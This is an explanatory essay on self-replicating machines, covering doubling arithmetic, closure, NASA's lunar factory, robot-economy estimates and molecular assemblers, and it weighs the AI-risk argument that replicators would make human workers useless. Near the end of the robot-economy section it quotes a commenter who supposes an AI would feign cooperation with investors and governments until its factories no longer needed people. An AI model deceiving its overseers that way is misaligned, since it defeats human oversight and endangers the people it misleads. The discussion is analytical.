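# Self-replicating nanotechnology, exponential growth and the usefulness of human workers

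## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A self-replicating machine can build a working copy of itself from materials in its surroundings. Algae and bacteria do this. No engineer has built an artificial machine that does it from raw materials without help, but mathematicians and engineers have studied the idea since the late 1940s, at sizes from smaller than a living cell to a factory on the Moon. Such machines attract interest largely because each copy can make further copies, so the population keeps doubling and a few machines become a very large number.

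A *replicator* may be a single machine that copies itself, or a set of machines that can copy itself only as a whole, such as a workshop with its own mine and power plant. Similarly, a spoonful of sourdough starter fed with flour and water grows into a jarful, and any spoonful of that will start another jar.

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have drawn from this a conclusion about human workers. Suppose that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at every kind of thinking, controls a population of replicators. It would soon have no use for human labour, they argue, because the energy and matter that keep a person alive would do more for it elsewhere. In five steps:

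1. Machines that copy themselves become possible.
2. They multiply until an input that nobody can make more of, such as sunlight or land, runs short.
3. That input becomes costly, because every unit of it has a valuable use.
4. A human worker needs some of the same input to stay alive, so the worker's upkeep becomes costly too.
5. Whoever or whatever controls the machines gains more by putting the worker's share of the input to another use.

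Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make most of this argument in a few lines of *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that people would survive a superintelligence only if they stayed useful to it or if it cared about them in particular. They say people could not stay useful, because AIs could get more out of human matter and energy by rearranging it. The five steps concern only usefulness. An AI that cared about people might keep them even if they used more resources than they produced, as people today keep horses they are fond of.

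Each step can fail independently of the others. Machines might copy nearly all of themselves and still need computer chips from outside. The first shortage might be of something that people hardly consume, such as copper, and bread can then stay cheap. Governments might step in before energy prices ruin anyone. The economist Noah Smith, quoted in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, grants that the owners of AI could bid up energy until people cannot afford food, but he expects most governments to limit how much AI may take. It is also not obvious that the strong gain by taking from the weak. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) disputes the common explanation that humans ignore ants because ants have nothing to offer that humans could not take.

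Eight cases test the steps of the argument. Self-copying factories and molecular assemblers (proposed machines that would build things molecule by molecule) address whether full copying is possible. The consumption of the biosphere and a robot economy grown to the Earth's limits show which input would run short, and how soon. The fate of horses after the engine and the wage models concern prices and upkeep. The last two cases, the paperclip maximiser (an imagined AI whose only goal is paperclips) and the dispute over the Earth's sunlight, concern what the controller would gain.

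### Growth by doubling

If a population of replicators doubles in a time T, then after a time t it has grown to

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the number, or the mass, at the start. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the whole field, derive the rule from machines that each build one copy per cycle, which gives 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Ten doublings multiply the start by about a thousand and twenty by about a million. The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave a well-known illustration in 1986, which Freitas and Merkle reprint. A replicator that takes 1,000 seconds to build a copy makes 36 copies in ten hours if it works alone. If every copy also sets to work, the ten hours yield more than 68 billion, which is 2 to the power 36.

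The size of the seed has little effect on how long growth takes. Robert Freitas described a lunar factory that would grow from a seed of 100 tons. If we take that as 100 tonnes, or 10^5 kg, and let it double without hindrance, it would reach the mass of the Earth, 6 × 10^24 kg, within 66 doublings, since the ratio of the two masses is 6 × 10^19, or about 2^65.7. A seed a thousand times heavier would need only ten fewer doublings, while halving the doubling time would halve the total time.

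| Doubling time | Wait from a 100-tonne seed | Wait from a 100,000-tonne seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 66 years | 56 years |
| 1 day | 66 days | 56 days |
| 1,000 seconds | 18 hours | 15½ hours |

The three doubling times are not arbitrary. A year is the upper end of what Freitas and Merkle suggest for a machine shop or industrial park. Algae double in less than a day, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in If Anyone Builds It's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. The 1,000 seconds are Drexler's. For a more modest target, a millionfold expansion, Freitas and Merkle reckon on 2 to 20 years with machine shops, too long for most investors. Twenty cycles of 1,000 seconds take under six hours. (The book prints 200,000 seconds, ten times what its own figures give.)

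### Why the growth bends

A colony would stop doubling before it weighed as much as a planet. Freitas and Merkle name four conditions for continuous exponential growth: abundant material, energy and information; somewhere to put the waste; no geometric obstacle to placing or moving new machines; and few losses from wear, predation or other restrictions. The controller can also stop the replication. In designs from 1980 that they review, each machine builds a fixed number of copies and then switches to useful production.

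The supply of parts is an early obstacle. *Closure* is the share of its parts, materials and energy that a replicating system supplies itself. A farm that saves its own seed and feeds its oxen on its own hay has higher closure than one that buys diesel, fertiliser and new seed every spring. Freitas and Merkle divide the requirement into matter, energy and information, where information means the ability to direct all the work. Getting close to 100 per cent is hard because the system has to make every component and also every tool that makes the components, as *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets out.

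The last few per cent matter because people remain useful as long as they make those parts. If each 100-tonne copy needs 5 tonnes of parts from outside, a million copies need 5 million tonnes, and copying can go no faster than outside suppliers can provide them. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an essay on replicators and AI, says that an ordinary machine shop can already make most of the components of another machine shop, but not the electronics or, perhaps, the bearings. He guesses that copying the rest would take about five years, which suggests a long middle period in which machines copy most of their own parts and the remainder comes from outside.

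With closure complete, the surroundings still set a ceiling. The usual model is the logistic equation,

dN/dt = R × N × (1 − N/K)

in which dN/dt is the rate at which the population grows, R is the fastest growth rate per machine and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the surroundings can support. While N is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. At half of K each machine adds copies at half the top rate, and near K growth stops. Plotted against time, the curve has the shape of a stretched S. The bend comes late. A population at 1 per cent of its ceiling has 99 per cent of the room still free, yet fewer than seven unhindered doublings would fill it.

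Geometry can slow the growth much sooner. If identical square factories on a plain each build copies on the plots next door, those in the middle soon have neighbours on all sides and nowhere to build, so only those at the edge can add more. The edge grows in proportion to the colony's width, while the area grows with the square of the width, so the population rises with the square of the number of cycles. Freitas and Merkle quote one such formula for squares, 2n² − 6n + 8 factories after n cycles. This gives 16 factories after four cycles, the same as doubling, but only 688 after twenty, when doubling would give 1,048,576. In space the colony can spread in three dimensions, but its population grows at best with the cube of time once travel speed is the limit. Scattering many seeds far apart delays the slowdown, but the gaps between them eventually fill.

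The argument about workers depends on growth reaching a limit, because without a shortage nobody would have a reason to begrudge a person food. The S-curve is therefore no objection to it. Slow growth at the edge does matter, because it can stretch the process from days to decades and give people time to respond.

### Shortage, wages and upkeep

If a bakery's only oven already runs day and night, buying more flour will not let it sell more bread. The oven is its *binding constraint*, the input whose shortage limits output. If the baker buys a second oven, the constraint may become her own working hours. Land, sunlight and the chemical elements are inputs that cannot be manufactured, which economists call *fixed factors*. Replicators would make ovens, and the machines that make ovens, very cheap, but they would not increase the sunlight reaching the Earth. In an economy full of replicators,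 shortages should therefore shift towards fixed factors, whose owners could charge high prices.

Wages depend on such shortages too. The *marginal product of labour* is the extra output from one more worker. If a third baker raises a bakery's daily output by 20 loaves, her marginal product is 20 loaves a day. In a competitive market this sets her wage, because an employer who paid her more than those loaves are worth would lose money, and one who paid her less would lose her to a rival. The *subsistence wage* is just enough to buy what a person needs to stay alive. A labourer whose pay goes entirely on plain food, rent and heating earns roughly that.

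Discussions of AI often confuse two ways a worker can fall behind machines. She can produce less than they do, or she can produce less than her upkeep costs, and no law of economics rules out the second. Suppose a machine bakes 1,000 loaves a day and a woman bakes 20. If her food and lodging cost the equivalent of 5 loaves, she still produces 15 more than she uses up, so somebody gains by employing her. Economists use comparative advantage, the ability to do a task while giving up less of other tasks, to explain why she can find work beside a machine that does everything better. But suppose the machines multiply until land and fuel are so expensive that her upkeep costs 25 loaves, the number the machines could bake with the same land and fuel. She now produces less than her upkeep costs, although she and the machine are each as productive as before, and an owner who cared only about bread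 would rather have the land.

The superiority of machines establishes only the first situation, but the conclusion about human workers depends on the second. *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes the optimistic case that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialise and trade, and that they will own the wealth that automation creates. Substitutability affects the wages people can earn, but people who own enough wealth can live without a wage, as pensioners do. However, the blogger charlesd353 points out in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* that a market wage need not be enough to live on, and cites Africa, where about 20 per cent of people are undernourished and 78 per cent cannot afford a healthy diet. Those figures cover everyone, not only workers, and a healthy diet costs more than survival, so they don't establish that wages are below subsistence. They do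 show that many people can be unable to buy food even when the world is able to produce plenty of it.

### From von Neumann to writing on AI risk

The mathematician John von Neumann lectured on self-reproducing machines in 1948 and 1949. Factories normally make things simpler than themselves, while living things have offspring as complex as they are. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for the threshold of complexity above which a machine could do the same. He proposed a universal constructor, which builds whatever a coded description specifies and passes on a copy of the description. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he wanted machines that could also do arbitrary useful work. Freitas and Merkle date the first printed version to 1951. Von Neumann began a more mathematical version, set on a grid of cells, in 1952 but never finished it. Arthur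 Burks completed the manuscript and published it as von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

In a 1959 lecture, printed as Feynman (1960), *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman imagined mechanical hands that build ten sets of hands at a quarter of their size, which build ten smaller sets each, and so on down to a billion tiny factories. He calculated that a billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would use less than 2 per cent of the material in one ordinary lathe. He also saw nothing in physics to prevent arranging atoms one by one. His hands were not replicators, because each set makes something smaller than itself and a person works the levers at the top. In 1980 a NASA summer study, which Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) edited as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, examined self-copying factories for the Moon. Drexler combined self-copying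 with small scale in *Engines of Creation*, published in the spring of 1986 along with the launch of the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded to promote the book's ideas. His assemblers would build things from molecules, including more assemblers.

Writers on AI risk adopted Drexler's machines as an example of what a superintelligence might invent. Yudkowsky and Soares still discuss them at length, citing Feynman as a forerunner and algae as proof that tiny solar-powered replicators can exist, but in *If Anyone Builds It* they add that their case does not depend on nanotechnology. The essay *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* goes further. It gives up the molecular machines for the sake of argument and claims that robot factories of ordinary size would be enough to replace human industry if they could copy themselves without human labor, though they would take longer to double.

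## Factories that copy themselves: NASA's lunar plant and the robot economy

NASA's 1980 summer study, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, proposed a lunar factory that could build its own replacement. The engineers wanted industry on the Moon without construction crews, because workers there would be expensive and in danger. An ordinary factory would eventually wear out or use up the ore around it, and people would have to fly up and rebuild it. Because the proposed plant was meant to do without workers, its design is a fair test of whether machines could take over all the work of making machines.

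### The lunar factory

The factory would grow from a "seed" of 100 tons. Mining robots resembling front loaders would scrape up lunar soil and haul it to a chemical plant, which would separate it into metals, oxides and process chemicals. A fabrication section would turn these into parts and electronics, and an assembly section would build new machines from them. The factory would also have paving robots that melt soil into basalt slabs for the floor, a roof of solar cells, a network of radio beacons to guide the robots, and a central computer. Freitas and Merkle put the seed's diameter at 120 metres and its power supply at 1.7 megawatts. The seed would take a year to unpack itself and could then build another 100 tons of machinery every year.

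The team assumed the one-year copying time rather than deriving it. They chose 100 tons partly because NASA could credibly land that much on the Moon, and they chose the year on similar grounds. Then they checked whether the machinery could keep up. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, estimates about a million parts averaging 0.1 kg each. A casting robot that prepares moulds for 100 parts at a time would have to start a new batch every 52 minutes, leaving about 30 seconds per part. The team thought this was feasible because most parts would be simple or have a pattern in stock.

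In a 1981 paper with William Zachary, Freitas projected that after 18 years of uninterrupted growth such a factory could produce more than 4 billion tons a year, roughly the industrial output of all humanity at the time. This assumes that all existing factories help build the next one and that each new factory joins in at once, which shortens the doubling time to about eight months. If each factory builds only its own copy, output doubles 17 times in the 18 years, the first of which is spent unpacking, and reaches about 13 million tons a year, some 300 times less.

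### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had assumed that a plant could supply at most 90 to 96 per cent of its own materials. The NASA team aimed for a plant that would supply all of its own materials, parts and energy. They did not insist that it supply all of its own information, so people on Earth might still direct the work by radio.

They came closest to showing closure for materials. Freitas measures the difficulty with an extraction ratio, the weight of soil that the factory must process to obtain enough of one element for a kilogram of new machinery:

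Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the finished machine, Iₙ its share of the soil, and Eₙ the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. If an element makes up 1 per cent of the machine but only 0.01 per cent of the soil, and the plant recovers 93 per cent of it, the factory must dig about 108 kg of soil for every kilogram of machine. If the factory extracts all its elements from the same soil, the element that is scarcest relative to need determines how much it digs.

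A factory built from the 84 elements used in American industry would need 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of factory, while the lunar design uses 18 elements and needs 45 kg. To copy a 100-ton seed in a year, the 18-element factory would process 4,500 tons of soil and the 84-element factory nearly 300,000. But in every case Freitas calculated, 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram was enough for more than 90 per cent closure. For the 84-element factory, going from 90 per cent to full closure therefore multiplies the soil needed by more than 200.

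Parts raise a similar difficulty, since any machine added to make a part has parts of its own. Freitas observes that the list of parts ends only if each part adds, on average, less than one new part to it. If the average is one half, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000. If it is 0.99, the list grows to 100,000. The NASA team never compiled such a list for the seed, because they expected it to take tens of thousands of hours. They argued instead that a few versatile processes, chiefly casting and laser cutting, could make every common class of part, such as bolts, shafts, pipes and springs. This argument is reasonable for bolts but weaker for precision bearings, and it does not cover computer chips, which need their own plant. The chip plant was estimated at 7 tons, 7 per cent of the seed, although the chips themselves weigh very little.

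Planners have therefore usually preferred to import parts that are hard to make but light to ship, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which engineers call "vitamin parts". Freitas and Zachary thought that it might be more economical to stop at 90 to 95 per cent closure and send the rest from Earth. A later volunteer project to update the NASA design, which Freitas and Merkle describe, aimed for 99 per cent closure by weight and left the remaining 1 per cent for later. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes to land only 10 tonnes, which would grow to 100 before the factory began to copy itself.

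Measuring closure by weight can make a factory look more independent than it is. A plant that makes 99 per cent of its own weight but no chips cannot complete a copy on its own.

### From the Moon to the whole economy

On Earth, a self-copying industry could start from existing mines, factories and workers. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider how it might grow once AI can do people's mental work in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they call rough. They expect physical work to start being automated later than mental work, because physical tasks are more varied than the mental work that matters most, there is much less data on how people do them, and they involve practical difficulties that computer work avoids. They also expect physical automation to proceed more slowly, partly because a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI takes to train.

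Davidson and Hadshar begin with a stage of AI-directed human labour. Workers would carry phones or other sensors, and AI would watch them and advise each one in real time. They allow a factor of about 2 for bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones, about 3 for running all firms as well as the top firms, and about 2 for the office workers who would move into manual jobs. The product is 12, and they settle on a gain in physical output of about tenfold.

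That looks generous. Some firms do better than others because they have better workers, so the factors for workers and for firms partly count the same thing. Doubling the number of manual workers doubles output only if there are enough tools and machines for them, and in this stage the machines have not yet begun to multiply. Davidson and Hadshar recognise part of the problem. They discount the gain for firms because, they argue, AI cannot quickly improve physical equipment without advanced robotics. Whatever its size, the overall gain comes only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently a person can work.

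Further growth would then have to come from fully autonomous robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect the replicator to be not a single robot but a whole array of factories, which would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Many of the first robots might be humanoid because today's equipment suits human bodies. The final stage Davidson and Hadshar describe is nanotechnology, with machines small enough to build much faster.

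### Estimating the first doubling

How fast could robot factories double at the start, with the physical technology of today and plenty of AI to run them? Davidson and Hadshar try two methods. One compares what a factory owns with what it produces:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

A factory worth $1 billion that produced $1 billion of new equipment a year could duplicate itself in a year. American manufacturing used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added about $2.6 trillion of value, so by the same calculation it would take roughly two years to duplicate itself. Davidson and Hadshar's note misprints these sums as billions and inverts the fraction in its summary table. They think the cost of human labour, which the calculation omits, would matter less than the advantage of running the factories day and night. They also estimate that better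 management by AI would shorten the time by a factor of 2 to 4, to a year or less.

The formula covers only manufacturing. A self-copying economy would also have to double its mines, power stations and railways, which require a lot of capital per dollar of output. Including them would lengthen the estimate, though Davidson and Hadshar do not calculate by how much.

Their other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average rate would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would earn enough to build another robot in five months.

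Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short, because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A maker might spread that cost over ten years of production, but if factories have to double in one year, each robot must cover ten times as much of it. By their figures, a robot takes about two years to earn back its cost if factory costs make up its whole price, and about a year and a half if they make up half. Building factories faster would also cost more, since a new one now takes one to two years to build and a five-month doubling would require building one in weeks. But they think costs might halve once AI replaces the human mental work in making robots, and they again arrive at about a year or less.

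They are right to trust the payback method less than the other one, because it values a robot's work at present wages. Once robots compete for manual jobs, the price of that work should fall, and the payback time in dollars becomes a poor guide to how long robots take to build robots.

In the main text Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the first doubling would take on the order of a year. At the end of the appendix that contains both calculations, however, they write "a few years". The longer figure fits the precedents they cite there, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong. For growth by a factor of a thousand, the choice between one year and three is a choice between ten years and thirty, if the pace never changes. (They expect it to quicken as robots become cheaper to make.)

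### Five weeks in a metal shed

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Carl Feynman, 2024) gives a much shorter estimate. It describes an "Autofac", a metal shed one metre on each side that holds a small robot and a miniature machine shop. Carl Feynman estimates that a machinist with a full-sized shop would need about a year to build another shop, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. He divides that time by five because tools at a fifth of normal size finish their movements in a fifth of the time, then by four because a robot that never rests does four times as much work as a person. He then doubles the result because the robot is clumsier, which gives a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

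At that pace one Autofac becomes about a thousand in a year and a billion in three. But the shed builds each copy from a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts rather than from rock, and each copy needs 3 kilowatts of electricity around the clock. Carl Feynman estimates that steel makes up 92 per cent of the input by weight and lubricants 6 per cent. Later generations would build windmills and a steel mill, and outsiders would then have to supply only a "starter pack" of about a kilogram per copy, including the electronics. Reaching a billion Autofacs would still take a billion starter packs, half of them delivered in the last five weeks.

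Energy use provides another way to check such figures. Dividing the energy needed to make a kilogram of machinery by the power that kilogram can use gives the time the machinery would take to make its own weight again. A full calculation does this for every component and takes a weighted average. If making industrial equipment takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram, and the equipment can use between 1 and 10 watts per kilogram, it would take between four months and three years to make its own weight. This assumes that no machine stands idle waiting for parts.

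The lunar seed would have 17 watts of power per kilogram. Over a year, that would supply about 540 megajoules for each kilogram copied, which is ample. The Autofac would use 60 watts per kilogram. It can be both small and fast because it plugs into a power supply that somebody else has built, and its five-week copying time doesn't include copying the power station.

| Estimate | Time for one doubling | What it leaves out |
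|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar seed | 1 year, by assumption | A full check of the parts list |
| Davidson and Hadshar, capital over value added | About 2 years; 1 year or less with AI management | Mines, power stations, transport |
| Davidson and Hadshar, robot payback | 5 months; about 1 year or less after corrections | Falling prices for robot work |
| Carl Feynman's Autofac | 5 weeks | Electronics, steelmaking, electricity supply |
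| Energy per kilogram over power per kilogram | 4 months to 3 years | Idle machines and delays |

The machine with the shortest time in the table also relies most on outside inputs. Estimates that include more of the economy cluster around a year or two, though none includes all of it.

### What could slow the first copies

Engineers who commented on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* mostly doubted that the outside supplies could stay so small. One pointed out that modern shops cut steel with carbide bits, which wear out and are a major cost. Carl Feynman replied that the Autofac could use hardened steel, as machinists once did, and resharpen it. The commenter answered that this steel also needs uncommon metals, and that manufacturers gave up the old methods because the new ones are cheaper. He thinks the industrial economy is already a self-copying machine, and that a simplified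 version will generally be less efficient.

Carl Feynman accepts the loss of efficiency because a machine made from fewer materials is quicker to copy, and he wants the shortest copying time that still leaves the machine producing more value than it consumes. He also had a good answer to a commenter who feared that each generation would be less precise than the last. He said that toolmakers worked out between 1750 and 1840 how to make more precise tools with less precise ones, and that an Autofac could apply the same methods in every generation. Nobody in the discussion had an equally good answer to several commenters' point that the shed cannot make its own processors or camera sensors. One commenter thought almost all the difficulty lay in such inputs.

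Supply chains also have minimum sizes. Carl Feynman roughly guesses that the smallest sensible steel mill would serve 15,000 Autofacs, so a colony would have to rely on steel from outside until it was large. He also seems too optimistic about wind power. He says a windmill's power rises with the fifth power of its height, but a commenter who worked through the physics found an exponent of about 2.4, so doubling the height would multiply the power by about 5 rather than 32.

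Mining may slow self-copying less than one would expect. In the comments on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, one reader asks whether a self-copying machine shop could secure its inputs by making every fourth product a mining or forestry robot. If that diverts only a quarter of the output, the doubling time lengthens by about a third. The reply is that such robots would probably slow the copying quite a bit more, because they have so many parts. Davidson and Hadshar are more optimistic about raw materials. They argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined better.

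They worry more about equipment that is slow to improve. Robots may become cheaper with every doubling of production, but if some essential type of factory or machine does not, it will hold back the rest. This limit is part of the copying process itself and could take effect long before sunlight or land runs short.

### How far robots build robots

The robot economy would start from a small base. Davidson and Hadshar added up the available counts in May 2025 and found that manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. More than half of these were "social-interaction and companion" robots from an industry survey, which probably include some that they had already counted, so their total is probably too high. SoftBank's Pepper, the most numerous humanoid, reached about 27,000 units, while Davidson and Hadshar allowed only 100 for recent models such as Tesla's. The number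 of robots of all kinds last took six years to double.

If there were 100,000 capable humanoid robots and their number doubled every year, they would match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers in about 15 years, or in about 45 years if each doubling took three years. Robots would add little to total output at first because people would so outnumber them.

Claims that robots can be made with little human work are much older than these machines. Freitas reports that in 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant in which robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention". The company still planned to employ 100 supervisors in the first year and 200 people within five years, as yearly output rose from $70 million to $300 million. It said this was less than a tenth of the usual workforce. FANUC's figures were plans that could not yet be checked against results.

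The same caution applies to robot prices. Davidson and Hadshar cite the investment firm ARK Invest's claim that the cost of robots halves each time production doubles, but they note that the firm does not publish its data.

An engineer's comment on Carl Feynman's post illustrates the gap between automatic and unattended production. A company where he had worked spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining completely. Its robotic cells commonly ran for six hours or more without attention, but people still had to look after them. He says machinists typically had to change worn cutting tools and remove tangled metal shavings, which no available robot could do. One engineer's recollection is thin evidence about industry as a whole, but it suggests that the last tasks left for people may be small, irregular ones that lists of a factory's main processes leave out.

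### Workers as the missing part

A 1980 workshop on space manufacturing reached a similar view. Freitas and Merkle quote its judgement that the "indispensable person in space" would be the repairman, because the technology of the day could not replace him in every situation. As long as a factory cannot repair itself, people supply part of its closure, even if they do only a tiny fraction of the work.

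The fraction of the work that still needs people can be valuable. Suppose that copying a factory takes 100,000 hours of work and machines can do all but 5,000. Each human hour then makes 20 hours' worth of factory possible. If engineers cut the human part to 1,000 hours, each human hour makes 100 hours' worth possible. Where machines are plentiful and suitable workers are scarce, owners could afford to pay those workers very well. Pay could therefore rise for years as machines take over more of the work. It could then drop once machines do all of it, because an additional worker would add nothing to the factory.

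Whether employers need more or fewer people as factories multiply depends on how quickly the human hours needed per factory fall. If the number of new factories doubles every year, total demand for human hours keeps rising as long as the hours needed per factory fall by less than half each year. Carl Feynman applies similar arithmetic to his Autofacs, which request human help when they are stuck. He notes that the help each one receives must shrink exponentially as their number grows. Otherwise, the supply of helpers would limit how fast the colony could grow.

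High pay is far from certain even then. Davidson and Hadshar say that wages for physical work might rise during the stage of AI-directed labour, but that this is less clear if the supply of workers grows a lot, as it would if office workers moved into these jobs. AI guidance could also make workers more interchangeable and so level out their pay. Not every gap in closure creates jobs, since an existing chip plant with a small staff could fill the gap in electronics. Higher pay for the last human tasks would also increase what employers could save by automating them.

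An AI that wanted people out of the way would have a practical reason to treat them well while it still needed their help. One commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* expects that such an AI, if it had no faster route than robot factories, would seem very cooperative and explain the factories' benefits to investors and governments. People would learn whether the cooperation was genuine only once the factories could run without them.

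## Molecular assemblers: the living cell, Drexler's design and its critics

Living cells already have the closure that factory designers struggle to achieve. A bacterium makes all its own parts, including the machinery that makes them, and under good conditions it divides in 15 to 20 minutes. Drexler's molecular assemblers would copy themselves in a similar way, but they would use stronger materials and make a much wider range of products. If they worked, they could cut the doubling time of an industrial system from a year or two to hours. Chemists and physicists have argued since the 1980s about whether they could work.

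### How a cell builds its parts

Most of a cell's working parts are proteins, which are chains of small molecules called amino acids. Living things use about 20 kinds. To make a protein, the cell first copies a gene from its DNA onto a strand of messenger RNA. A molecular machine called the ribosome then moves along the strand and reads it three letters at a time. Each group of three letters stands for one amino acid, which a carrier molecule brings and the ribosome joins to the growing chain. A stop signal ends the chain, which then folds into a shape that depends on the order of its amino acids.

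A ribosome can therefore make an enormous variety of proteins, including those in another ribosome, if it gets the right instructions. Some of these proteins are enzymes, which speed up chemical reactions and help cells produce other materials. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the examples of bone and lignin, the substance that stiffens wood.

Bacteria double fastest in a rich broth that contains ready-made amino acids. The gut bacterium *E. coli* takes about an hour to double on glucose and salts alone. Growth is harder for algae, because they build themselves from carbon dioxide, water and dissolved salts using sunlight. Most strains need ten to twenty hours to double, though one recently developed strain takes just over two.

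Algae show that a factory about a thousandth of a millimetre wide can copy itself using sunlight, but not that such a factory could make whatever its owner wanted. No cell makes steel or computer chips. Cells also work in water, at moderate temperatures, and mostly with a handful of elements. Bacteria that live on rock grow very slowly because rock contains little chemical energy they can use, according to a biologist commenting on *For FAI*, an essay by a materials scientist who doubts that nanotechnology belongs in the case for AI risk. Faster growth on rock would need another source of energy.

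### Drexler's two kinds of machine

Drexler proposed building things by *mechanosynthesis*. A machine would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the object under construction, so that it bonded only there. Yudkowsky and Soares compare ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of LEGO bricks and hoping that some click together. In this analogy, a ribosome joins preassembled sets of bricks, while mechanosynthesis would place single bricks by hand.

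In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A tape would carry the instructions, and conveyors would bring molecules to the arm. In his estimate, which Freitas and Merkle reprint, an arm would contain about a million atoms, a simple computer about 100 million, and the whole machine less than 150 million. Drexler assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds.

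Drexler chose a million a second for two reasons. The fastest enzymes process almost that many molecules, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm should be able to swing about fifty million times as often. The comparison with enzymes is generous, because the fast ones repeat a single simple reaction, whereas a ribosome, which has to select the right block each time, adds only about 20 amino acids a second. He expected conveyors to remove most of the delay caused by selection by delivering the right molecule at the right moment.

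In his 1992 technical book *Nanosystems*, Drexler worked out the physics in much more detail and arrived at slower machines. His smallest assembler would carry out about 200 operations a second and take about a day, or roughly 17 million operations, to build something as complex as itself. Freitas and Merkle point out that Drexler gave no method for separating the new machine from its parent without disturbing the controlled environment inside the parent.

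The book's larger design is a desktop factory that would weigh about a kilogram and turn a solution of small organic molecules into a kilogram of products every hour. Fixed machines would make tiny blocks, larger machines would join the blocks, and so on through ten stages. The factory could copy itself in about an hour, but Freitas and Merkle note that it would have to make all of its own components. The famous copying time of 1,000 seconds comes from a rough sketch in a popular book, and the engineering study that followed suggests an hour to a day.

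### Why smaller machines copy themselves faster

The time a machine needs to make its own weight is

T = M / (m × f)

where M is the mass of the machine, m is the mass it adds in each operation and f is the number of operations per second. Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, applies this to a scanning probe microscope, an instrument that can feel and move single atoms with a very sharp tip. Suppose that it weighs 2 kg, measures 10 cm and places ten carbon atoms a second, each weighing 2 × 10^-26 kg. It would take 10^25 seconds to place its own weight in atoms, or about 300 million billion years.

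If the tool is made ten times smaller in every direction, its mass falls by a factor of 1,000, and it can move about ten times as fast because each movement is shorter. It still places one atom at a time, so T falls by a factor of 10,000. T is therefore proportional to the fourth power of the tool's length. A tool a million times smaller than the original, 100 nanometres across, would have a T 10^24 times shorter, or 10 seconds. (Phoenix's published figures for both tools are ten times too high.) The smaller tool would have to perform ten million operations a second, about ten times the rate of the fastest known enzymes. Phoenix thinks that even 10,000 seconds would be very worthwhile, and notes that an inkjet printer takes about that long to print its own weight in ink.

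The fourth power applies only when tools of every size add the same tiny amount at each step. If a whole workshop shrinks in proportion, including the pieces it handles, each copy takes the same number of steps, and only the quicker movement saves time. A workshop a million times smaller would then copy itself a million times faster, in about half a minute instead of a year, although friction, heat and chemistry would not scale in the same way.

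Large factories made of small machines lose some of the advantage. In a design by Merkle, four half-size cubes feed each full-size cube. Adding another level multiplies the mass by eight but the output by only four, so the factory takes twice as long to produce its own weight. Freitas and Merkle give the rule that replication time grows with the cube root of mass. If a 1 kg factory needs an hour, a one-tonne factory of the same type needs ten hours. An owner could avoid the delay by building many small factories instead of one big one.

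### Assemblers in the wild and factories on a desk

The 1986 machine would float in a bottle of suitable chemicals. A machine that copied itself outdoors would need much more equipment. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the technology's risks, on what this would take. Each tiny machine would have to move around, protect itself with a shell, carry a full set of plans and the computers to read them, break down whatever chemicals it found, and turn them into new machinery.

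A *nanofactory* avoids most of these demands. Its machines stay bolted to a frame, which supplies them with purified chemicals, power, cooling and instructions, and they stop working if someone removes them. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix tries to work out such a system in detail, including its cooling and error rates. Some of the tiny parts are bound to fail, so he adds spares at every level. If each device has less than a 3 per cent chance of failing, a group of eight with one spare is more reliable than a single device. He calculated that even this deliberately crude factory might build another factory, perhaps one twice its size, in less than a day.

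Phoenix and Drexler argued in 2004 that useful manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, calls systems that do not replicate themselves simpler and more efficient. A lorry would carry less cargo if it also had to carry an oil refinery, and a manufacturer similarly has no reason to build equipment for processing raw materials into every machine.

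| Replicator | Time for one copy | What it takes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in rich broth | 20 minutes | Ready-made nutrients |
| Most algae | 10 to 20 hours | Sunlight, carbon dioxide, water, salts |
| Drexler's sketch of 1986 | 1,000 seconds | A bottle of suitable chemicals |
| Drexler's smallest assembler, 1992 | About a day | Feedstock, power and control signals |
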